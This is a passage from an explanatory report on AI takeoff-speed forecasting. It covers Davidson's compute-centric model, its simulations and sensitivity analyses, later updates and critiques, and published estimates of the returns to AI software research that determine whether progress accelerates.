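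$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \text{increase in output} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1-1/\rho}$$

At the default ρ, the upper exponent is 3. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies research output by 1.25 to 2, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. These ranges ignore the cap that machines and experiments place on output. They also describe only the immediate effect, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner.

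As a rough example, if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year from human effort alone, about the average that Davidson calculates for the gap, going from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP takes eight years in a plain threshold model. If AI also speeds up this growth, but only by the lower limit, growth is 1.25 times as fast between 20% and 50% automation, and the 1.7 orders of magnitude take 2.7 years. From 50% onwards growth is twice as fast, and the other 2.3 orders take 2.3 years. AGI then arrives after five years instead of eight, with no change in the training requirement.

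This calculation overstates the speedup because research does not directly raise training budgets, but it also understates it because AI would probably soon do more work on the tasks it takes over than people did. In the full simulation, human investment alone would take about 12 years to cross the gap, and automation cuts this to about five. Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already be able to automate 40% of those in AI research.

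By the same calculation, a wider gap can bring AGI sooner, which many readers find backwards. If the requirement for AGI stays at 10^36 FLOP but the gap widens to six orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^30 FLOP and starts helping earlier. Takeoff then lasts 7.5 years instead of five, but AGI arrives a year and a half sooner. In the real world, this holds only if the cause of the wider gap doesn't change the other parameters. If the gap is wide because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the same difficulty could also slow research and investment, and AGI might come later.

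### The wake-up point

Davidson thinks investors and governments have underestimated what advanced AI could earn. In the model, they "wake up" when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and investment then grows faster:

| Investment by people | Annual growth before wake-up | Annual growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital in hardware research | about 4% | 17% |
| Labour in software research | about 20% | 25% |
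| World spending on AI compute | – | 22% |
| Share of the world's AI compute in the largest run | no change after 2030 | about 75%, up to a cap |

These are continuous growth rates, so 75% means slightly more than doubling each year. The gains from human investment and automation multiply. If people double the resources going into hardware research and AI doubles what those resources achieve, research input rises fourfold.

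The growth rates after wake-up come from loose historical comparisons. For spending on compute, *Takeoff speeds report* looks at munitions production in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45% growth a year), revenue at the chipmaker TSMC (14% to 29%), and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. For hardware research, it looks at civilian research in the United States after the war (17% growth a year) and recent research spending by Nvidia (19%). Davidson calls such numbers guesses informed by weakly relevant data.

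Faster growth in hardware research spending takes a long time to have its full effect, because progress depends on cumulative spending. If cumulative spending grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double about every nine months. But when growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10% a year. Davidson suspects that the model makes this delay too long, since a sudden jump in spending would shorten it.

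The share of chips used in the largest training run can change much faster. Davidson caps it at 10% of the world's yearly computing, equivalent to using 30% of all AI chips for four months. He estimated in 2022 that developers could still increase this share by three to four orders of magnitude, but expected only one or two to remain by 2030. If two remain, a company that bought most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year might achieve nearly all of that increase in a single training run. Larger training runs before then would make this jump smaller.

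The single wake-up date is a simplification that already fits events poorly. The default settings put 6% automation at around 5 × 10^30 FLOP, well above the roughly 10^29 FLOP that the largest training runs of 2026 use if they follow the 10.7-fold trend. But developers have been increasing their training budgets for years, so investment probably responds to AI's promise gradually and well before the model's threshold.

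### How wide is the gap?

The 20% starting point is arbitrary. Davidson rejected 5% because one success such as automated driving might be enough to reach it, and 50% because AI would by then already be transforming the economy. To estimate how much more compute AGI needs than this weaker system, he combined eight kinds of evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
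|---|---|---|
| AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, and the largest run in 2022 used 3 × 10^24 | at most 12 | 5 |
| AI in 2022 was far from automating 20% of tasks | lowers that limit to about 9 | 3 |
| Some tasks may need much longer feedback in training | more than 5 | 2 |
| AI finds some domains much easier than others | about 5 | 4 |
| AI improves with compute within one domain | about 5 | 3 |
| Larger-brained animals are more capable | about 3 | 2 |
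| Larger-brained people score slightly higher on IQ tests | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Automating part of a job is often impractical | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The comparison between domains uses extrapolations of how language models' scores improve with scale. The first benchmark to reach 90% did so with about four orders of magnitude less compute than the last. Davidson subtracted one order of magnitude from this gap because newer training methods scale better, then added two because real jobs vary more than language benchmarks.

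The IQ estimate starts from studies suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain ten times as large and add about 110 points, which Davidson thinks is enough to go from performing less than 20% of economic tasks to performing nearly all. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap between those two levels is two orders of magnitude. With a narrower IQ range and different assumptions about training, he gets as little as half an order of magnitude. He then raises his estimate because AI's strengths are much more uneven than a person's.

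The last row depends on how jobs divide into smaller tasks. If every job needed 90 out of 100 small tasks, and a company could use AI in a job only once AI could do 80 of those 90, AI might have almost no economic effect until it could do about 80 tasks. Soon afterwards, it would take over most jobs completely. By this reasoning, AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy might already be close to AGI.

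Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude comes partly from a weighted average of these estimates, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He would guess two to three if AGI needed 10^30 FLOP, and five to six if it needed 10^38 or more.

The reviewer objected that the gap should measure how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest, and that some of this evidence doesn't measure that. Progress within one domain is weak evidence about the gap, since AI had already passed the best people at Go when it could barely begin other work. Using the full range of human skill at Go can even overstate the gap, because only the very best players earn a living from the game. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also argues that averaging the estimates makes no sense if they are only lower limits. If the brain comparisons give a lower limit of two orders of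 magnitude and the comparison between domains gives four, the gap is at least four.

The reviewer recommended picturing the problem as a landscape, an image from Hans Moravec. Each task covers an area proportional to its economic value, at a height that reflects its difficulty for AI. Rising AI capability floods the land from the bottom up. The gap depends on the difference in height, so measuring how steep one hill is doesn't show how large the gap is.

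*Takeoff speeds report* includes this picture, crediting David Schneider-Joseph, and accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges that results within one domain underestimate the gap, and that counting only paid Go players would roughly halve the Go estimate. But it keeps the evidence in the table with a weight of 3, and the final estimate still relies on averaging.

The reviewer is right about the averaging. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, correcting it would make the gap wider than four orders of magnitude. If AGI needs less, the upper limit on the gap matters more than other evidence, such as evidence from brains or benchmarks. If AGI needs only 2 × 10^32 FLOP, as in Crox's update, and the largest runs of 2026 use about 10^29, measured the same way, without reaching 20% automation, the gap cannot be much more than three orders of magnitude.

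### What the model leaves out

Davidson lists several omissions, which would not all change the model's predictions in the same direction. The model assumes that companies use AI as soon as it is worthwhile. If they adopted it later, early systems would start helping later, so AGI would come later and takeoff would be slower. He expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where customers and regulators have less say. If companies adopted stronger AI more quickly than weaker AI, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts. He allows for some of this by choosing a narrower gap, but the reviewer doubts that a narrower gap can represent delay. For growth to keep accelerating without limit, the delay between inventing something and using it must shrink towards zero, and the model includes no reason why it would.

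In the model, workers also move instantly to tasks that AI cannot do. Real workers would need time to retrain, which would leave fewer people improving AI and delay AGI. Davidson leaves out data and training environments, which could slow takeoff if developers took a long time to produce them or speed it up if they could produce them quickly. He also leaves out the automation of research outside software and hardware, which would presumably speed takeoff up somewhat, and he assumes investment levels instead of modelling what investors stand to gain. *GATE* (2025), a later model, treats AI development and the whole economy together in more detail.

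The model represents effective compute as a smooth curve, so it leaves out sudden advances, such as a new idea that crosses most of the gap in effective compute at once. Of the model's omissions, this is the most likely to produce a very fast takeoff. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The reviewer thought such a shortcut considerably more likely, and would not have been shocked if a new prompting method or model design had led to AGI within a few years. But if no shortcut appeared, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did, because the gap was probably wider than Davidson assumed.

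Davidson adjusts the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year upward by about ten percentage points, mainly to allow for sudden advances, but he also makes takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for the delays.

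## How the Full Takeoff Model's results change with its settings

Davidson made these adjustments to the results of 10,000 simulations. He announced the model in January 2023, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, so the simulations don't account for effective compute having grown faster than he expected. They still give the broadest view of how the model behaves, because they vary all the important settings at once.

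### The 2023 simulations

For each setting, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, meaning one that makes takeoff faster. Each simulation was equally likely to draw its value from between the conservative value and the best guess or from between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each range, the draws were even on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 10 and 100 was as likely as one between 100 and 1,000.

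The training requirement was the one exception. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson took it from Cotra's distribution and raised it tenfold, because AGI is a higher bar than the transformative AI that Cotra was forecasting. He also cut the chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The resulting median was about 10^36 FLOP.

Davidson linked some of the settings, so when spending on software research grows quickly in a simulation, spending on hardware research usually does too. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide effective FLOP gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson suspects he made these links too strong, which would make extreme results too common. But no linked setting can go beyond its conservative or aggressive value, which makes extreme results too rare.

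He also had the program redraw any combination in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This mostly removed wide gaps, because a wide gap means AI can do the easiest tasks with very little compute. The median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

| Point in the distribution | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Takeoff duration (years) | Same interval for AI research tasks only (years) | Davidson's own forecast of takeoff duration (years) |
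|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

The last column includes Davidson's adjustments for sudden advances and for delays. They barely change the median but make both extremes more likely.

Each column is a separate distribution, so a row does not describe one possible future. The simulations with the median arrival date are generally not the ones with the median takeoff. The median dates by which AI can automate 20% of tasks and all tasks are 2038 and 2043, five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. The durations also leave out the 11% of simulations in which full automation does not happen before 2100.

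With every setting at its best guess, takeoff lasts five years, noticeably longer than in the simulations. The narrower median gap accounts for about one year of the difference. Another year comes from simulations in which AI research is much easier to automate than other work. In these, AI has taken over most of the research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, and the rest of the takeoff goes quickly. Takeoff therefore looks slower when Davidson measures it by research tasks alone.

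### Lower and higher compute requirements

Because many people thought 10^36 FLOP was too high, Davidson repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31.

| Result | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10% point | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 90% point | 2100 or later | 2054 |
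| Takeoff duration, 10% point | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff duration, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff duration, 90% point | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Lowering the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years, or about two years per order. It also shortens takeoff, for two reasons. First, the gap cannot be wider than the distance between today's largest training run and AGI, so a low requirement rules out wide gaps. Second, developers reach the start of the gap earlier, while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. They can then raise that share quickly and cross much of a narrow gap just by spending more on one run.

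A comparison with Cotra's model shows how feedback from AI weakens the effect of the requirement on the date:

| Requirement for AGI (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Date in Bio Anchors | Date in the Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the compute requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP delays AGI by twelve years in Cotra's model but by only six in Davidson's. Davidson also widens the gap between the requirements for AGI and for AI that can do 20% of tasks, from four orders of magnitude to six. The requirement for the weaker AI therefore rises only from 10^32 to 10^33 FLOP, so it arrives slightly later and then helps with the remaining progress to AGI. The delay would be longer if the gap stayed at four orders of magnitude, and according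 to Open Philanthropy's summary, these comparisons are very sensitive to the gap.

The table's date of 2044 is later than the 2040 date that Crox took as the model's original prediction for the same requirement. Davidson estimates that letting AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer brings AGI forward by about five years. The table probably leaves out this tradeoff, which would explain most of the difference.

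Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who tried the model when Davidson released it, used a much lower requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and a gap of only 100. In his run, AI could automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth began in mid-2028. He said this was close to a forecast he had written almost two years earlier.

His figure of 4% for 2024 fits Crox's later estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with a central guess of 2.5%. His figure of 32% for 2026 is harder to check. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, but research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the share of tasks it can automate, weighted by economic value. So the evidence is compatible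 with 32% but does not confirm it. The match for 2024 also does not show that 3 × 10^29 is the right requirement, since a different gap or growth rate could have produced the same 4%.

### The 2025 update

In early 2025, Crox gave the model 12-fold annual growth in effective compute and a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He also reported the effect of each change on its own:

| Settings | Full automation |
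|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| 12-fold growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone brings the date forward by eight years, and faster growth alone by five or six. Together they bring it forward by less than the sum, because developers gain each order of magnitude sooner when growth is faster, so lowering the requirement by an order of magnitude saves less time.

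Crox based the growth rate on data showing that software efficiency was rising about 3-fold a year, but he had to choose how to produce that rate in the model. He kept Davidson's returns to software research at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. Higher returns and slower growth in inputs would have fitted the same trend. The dates before AI does much of the research would hardly change, but progress would accelerate more once it did. To predict how strong that acceleration will be from past growth in efficiency, forecasters therefore also need to know how quickly research effort has grown.

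The lower requirement depends more on judgement. Crox estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then calculated how much more compute full automation would need, using Davidson's settings, which imply a gap of roughly six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation. His main evidence for the 2.5% was a set of research engineering tasks on which the systems did about as well as people given four hours. He acknowledged that it is hard to infer a share of all research from such tests.

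A modest error in the 2.5% would not matter much. If the right figure were 1%, the requirement would rise by less than half an order of magnitude, to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. An error in the six orders of magnitude would matter more, because a longer tail of difficult tasks could add several orders of magnitude to the requirement without making AI any less useful in 2024.

Crox described three scenarios outside the main simulation, in which he slowed growth in his central and conservative cases to allow for limits on budgets and energy:

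| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks automated in 2024 | Distance from 1% to 100% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders of magnitude | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders of magnitude | about 2035 |

His average was 2030. As of October 2026, the aggressive scenario has less than three months left and looks very unlikely to come true. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. With his requirement and a gap of 10,000, 20% automation takes about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He put the leading systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP in the same terms. If the 10.7-fold annual growth has continued since then, the largest training runs of late 2026 use about 10^29 FLOP, which puts compute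 ahead of the central scenario's schedule.

That is only a partial test, because nobody has measured what share of AI research current systems could automate by the model's definition. The central scenario is still possible, but its boldest claim is that AI will go from doing a fifth of the research to all of it during 2027 and 2028.

Crox's simulation is harder to believe after full automation. In the two years around that point, software efficiency rises by six to seven orders of magnitude and FLOP per dollar by about four. Most of the growth comes in the year after full automation. A 10,000-fold improvement in chips within two years would be extraordinary in an industry that takes two to five years to build a factory. The model assumes an average delay of only one year between designing a chip and selling it. Crox also suspects that the model retrains the largest AI system continuously,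 so each advance in software speeds up the next almost at once, whereas real developers take months to train a new system. These assumptions affect the size of the later burst much more than the arrival date.

### Which settings matter most

To find out which settings affect takeoff duration most, Davidson changed one at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. He ranked them as follows:

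1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, λ.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly tasks that AI cannot do hold research back.
7. How far longer thinking time can replace training compute.

Epoch AI calls its own analysis "superficial". Changing one setting at a time misses combinations, such as a low training requirement that also forces the gap to be narrow. A setting's rank also depends on how far apart Davidson placed its two extreme values, and the training requirement ranks first partly because he was so unsure of it.

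The growth of investment after companies "wake up" to AI's potential is not on the list, although Davidson spent much of his report on it. Crox found that raising the growth of semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year shortened takeoff by only about four months. Takeoff is too short for new chip factories to make much difference, but the software settings affect research that AI is already speeding up.

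For the arrival date, several separate tests give a rough ranking:

| Change | Effect on the arrival date |
|---|---|
| Lower the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 8 years earlier |
| Let AI speed up its own development before AGI | about 6 years earlier |
| Raise growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year | 5 to 6 years earlier |
| Let longer thinking time replace some training compute | about 5 years earlier |
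| Assume that software efficiency doubles every one to two years instead of every 2.5 | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| Let training budgets take a larger share of the world economy | about 2 years earlier |
| Widen the gap from 4 to 6 orders of magnitude without changing the requirement for AGI | 1.5 years earlier |

These effects can't be summed, and some of the changes overlap. For example, faster software progress is also part of the 12-fold growth. But the compute requirement has the largest effect on both the date and the takeoff duration. The gap has the second-largest effect on the duration. It affects the date much less, and in the opposite direction from what most people expect.

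### Two results that look backwards

The code starts from the requirement for AGI and works down, so a narrower gap raises the requirement for weaker AI, which then starts helping later. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

Any model in which weaker AI helps to build stronger AI should give this result if the requirement for AGI stays fixed and the requirement for weaker AI rises, so the result is not a flaw. It is misleading only if a forecaster treats it as a general rule that slower takeoff means earlier AGI.

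A critic who examined the code gave a counterexample. If companies find it hard to hand the more difficult tasks to AI, that is a reason to expect a wide gap, but also to expect that AI working on easy tasks cannot make up for a shortage of people on hard ones, and that few will buy very expensive AI. The critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, changed ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and stopped thinking time from replacing training compute. Takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later, even though the compute needed to train it had not changed.

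The other odd result is that raising the compute requirement for AGI can make early automation happen sooner, because the code also uses the gap between the requirements for 20% automation and AGI to space out the tasks below the 20% mark. When the critic raised the AGI requirement to 10^39 FLOP and left the 20% requirement at 10^32, AI reached the wake-up point about two and a half years sooner.

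Kokotajlo's settings give an even stranger case. When his requirement for AGI rises from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 FLOP and his gap from 100 to 100,000, the requirement for 20% automation also rises, from 3 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. But the requirement for 5% automation falls from about 6 × 10^26 to less than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and wake-up comes sooner.

The critic rewrote this part of the code so that the requirements for the easiest tasks depend only on the requirement for 20% automation. To compare the two versions, he imagined that AI able to do 20% of tasks needed only a clever new prompting method to do everything else. The requirement for AGI then drops to 10^32 FLOP and the gap almost disappears:

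| Effect of the discovery | Davidson's code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 3 years later | no change |
| AGI | just over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |

The rewritten version makes more sense, because a trick for doing hard tasks is no reason to think that easy ones need more compute than before. Davidson defends his version by arguing that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. That may be a fair guess for someone who knows little about either group, but his code applies it as a fixed rule even when the forecaster has better information.

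So this result does come from a flaw in the model. In the critic's examples, the flaw shifts important dates by two or three years, which is less than they shift when the training requirement changes by a few orders of magnitude. The flaw is most likely to mislead forecasters who change the requirement for AGI while trying to keep the model's near-term predictions the same, as people naturally do when they compare their views with Davidson's.

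### Whether any setting removes the acceleration

The model's website gives a 74% probability of "slow takeoff". It uses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, which *Takeoff speeds report* explains. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now takes about twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff can involve far faster growth than any in history.

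Christiano's definition concerns how suddenly the economy speeds up, which he measured by comparing how long successive doublings take. He expected each doubling to take about half as long as the one before. Davidson expects a few doublings to take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones to take slightly more than half as long. *Takeoff speeds report* finds that none of the economy's doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the previous one, but several around the Industrial Revolution did.

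Progress in AI can also be much faster than the economic definition suggests. These are the median doubling times in Davidson's main simulations:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
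| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Growth in software efficiency barely speeds up between ten and five years before full automation. In the last year, efficiency doubles about every ten weeks, nearly fifteen times as fast as nine years earlier. This compresses years of progress into months, so the typical simulation contains an intelligence explosion that begins shortly before AI can do everything. The simulated economic changes are almost certainly too fast, because the model assumes that companies adopt AI without delay.

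A toy version of the model in Open Philanthropy's summary shows why this pattern persists when the requirement or the gap changes. It treats progress from no automation to full automation as a distance of one. Without help from AI, developers move at a speed of one. With help, their speed is one divided by the remaining distance, so they move twice as fast at the halfway point and ten times as fast when a tenth remains. The last 80% then takes 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, a 2.5-fold speedup that matches the one in the full simulation.

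A wider gap takes more years to cross, but progress is still ten times as fast when a tenth of the gap remains. To weaken the acceleration itself, a forecaster has to change how strongly research responds to automation. The model limits how far this response can be weakened, because automating half of all research tasks at least doubles research input, however poorly AI labour substitutes for human labour. A strong penalty for parallel research reduces automation's effect, and a shortage of computers for experiments could reduce it further.

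Slow automation also makes the acceleration gentler. Suppose AI takes 15 years to reach half of all research tasks and another ten to reach 90%, and that it works no faster than the people it replaces. Over the first 15 years, automation adds about 5 percentage points a year to the growth of research input, on top of the 25% that Davidson expects from hiring. With returns of 1.25, growth in software efficiency rises from 31% a year to at most 37%. It could reach about 51% over the next ten years. The growth rate would take 25 years to rise by two-thirds, which most people would call smooth, although automating the last 10% of tasks could still make it rise more sharply.

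Few of Davidson's settings produce such a slow takeoff. He found it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Even with a requirement of 10^39 FLOP and a gap of seven orders of magnitude, takeoff lasted 8.6 years in the critic's test, or 11 years with the rewritten code. A longer takeoff generally also needs other unfavourable settings, such as slow growth in investment, low returns to research or a heavy penalty for working in parallel. Only 1% of the simulations that reach full automation before 2100 have a takeoff longer than 28 years.

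Slow takeoff may be more likely than these numbers imply. AI took decades to go from beginner to world champion at chess, Go and draughts, and Davidson accepts that this is a reason to doubt a model in which AI crosses the human range on most paid work in less than ten years. He replies that investment in game-playing AI grew more slowly and that the programs did nothing to speed up their own development. Both points are reasonable, but they explain the difference only if AI speeds up its own development as much as the model assumes.

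The critic also argued that the ten-year limit follows from the model's structure. If AI could learn easy tasks from plentiful data but harder ones required data that took many years to collect, investors might lose interest halfway. Takeoff would then be slow even if AGI needed relatively little compute. Since the model leaves out data and assumes investment keeps growing, no settings can represent this case.

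In the model, no plausible setting stops progress from speeding up while AI is taking over research. Depending on the settings, this acceleration can take anywhere from months to decades. Whether progress keeps accelerating after AI does all the research depends largely on the returns to software research, and Davidson's default of 1.25 is only slightly above the threshold of 1.

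## When returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate

The threshold of 1 follows from Jones's equation in two steps. Suppose AI does all the research, and developers have a fixed stock of chips on which to run it. If better software halves the computing that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort L is therefore proportional to software efficiency A. Replacing L with kA, where k is a constant, gives the growth rate:

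$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\,\frac{(kA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = \delta k^{\lambda}$$

The larger workforce adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of new improvements subtracts β. If λ is greater than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

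If a fixed number of humans do the research instead, growth fades for any positive β. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of past progress in AI algorithms are consistent with this, since none found acceleration without the extra feedback from AI systems doing research.

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) explains the threshold without exponents. If one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency, the same chips can run two AI researchers after two months. Progress then slows if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, because the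 second then takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, progress stays at the same pace.

### How fast progress accelerates or fades

In Jones's equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, r is equal to λ, and a first doubling of 12 months leads to these times:

| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
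|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |

At λ = 1.2, efficiency reaches infinity in less than eight years. But the pace of progress takes almost four years to double and about seven to rise tenfold, so it would not look like an explosion for most of that time.

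Two fields with the same r can also accelerate at different speeds, because r is the ratio of λ to β and the speed depends on λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but the second doubling takes 11.2 months instead of 10.4.

The threshold is exactly 1 only if research effort is proportional to A. That is true if A measures inference efficiency, meaning how much work an AI system does per unit of compute after training. Most estimates of r use training efficiency instead. A developer who needs less compute to train a given system can train a better one on the same chips, which gives better researchers but not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to training efficiency, but call this potentially questionable. If doubling training efficiency raised the effective workforce by only 41%, or half a doubling, r would have to exceed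 2 before progress accelerated. The threshold could be below 1 if a few much better systems could do research that no number of weaker ones could.

The threshold also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI first takes over research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours. At that rate, expert-level AI could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

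If the pace of progress jumps a lot at first, it can stay fast for a while even with r below 1. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency therefore rises about 30-fold in ten months. The same gain would take two and a half years at Forethought's estimate of the present rate, one doubling every six months. With r = 3, each doubling is faster than the last, and the second takes 19 days while the fifth takes less than five days.

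### Estimating r from past research

No company has fully automated its research, so every estimate of r comes from research that people did. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio equals r if efficiency has grown at a steady rate, because L^λ must then have risen exactly as fast as A^β.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this method to language models. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, or 1.24 doublings a year. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Dividing the efficiency doublings by the staff doublings gives an r of 1.07.

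The weak point of this estimate is the growth rate of efficiency. Tadepalli prefers to measure it by the fall in the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Based on the prices of openly available models, and after removing the effect of better chips, that compute falls 3.2-fold a year. Using this figure alone would put r at 1.36. Because it rests on a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the efficiency gain to 2.5-fold a year. Allowing for the uncertainty in both growth rates gives a 95% interval for r from 0.45 to 2.52, with 56% of simulated values above 1. The estimate of r covers only efficiency, and Tadepalli sets a separate condition for the range of tasks AI can do.

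Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measure research effort by counting papers, which has the advantage of giving more weight to researchers who produce more. For language models, they count papers listed under natural language processing and deep learning in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their data on efficiency is a single average growth rate rather than yearly figures, so they assume that progress was steady. They then estimate λ and β using Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89.

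Tadepalli also lists older estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated an intelligence explosion using a value based on computer vision.

| Source | Field | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | Playing strength of programs over time | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | Number of researchers and training efficiency | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
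| Forethought | AI software as a whole | Judgement based on several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Earlier work on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Number of papers and average efficiency gain | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Number of papers and average efficiency gain | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
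| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Number of papers and average efficiency gain | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | Company staff and pooled efficiency gains | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates in the table are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The agreement among the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three rows concern computer vision and several analyses come from Epoch AI, which makes shared errors likely.

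Chess has the best data on progress, because ratings record how strong programs were at different times, so researchers don't have to rely on a single average. It also has the only central estimate below 1. Forethought reasonably gives chess less weight than computer vision, because chess has less in common with the most advanced AI, but this means giving less weight to the most accurate data.

Forethought also reports r values of 1.6 for the data needed for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. For algorithms in general, it compares a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this number. Close to half of the families of algorithms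 in the underlying study had barely improved in decades, so r for many of them would be near zero.

### The 17-month calculation

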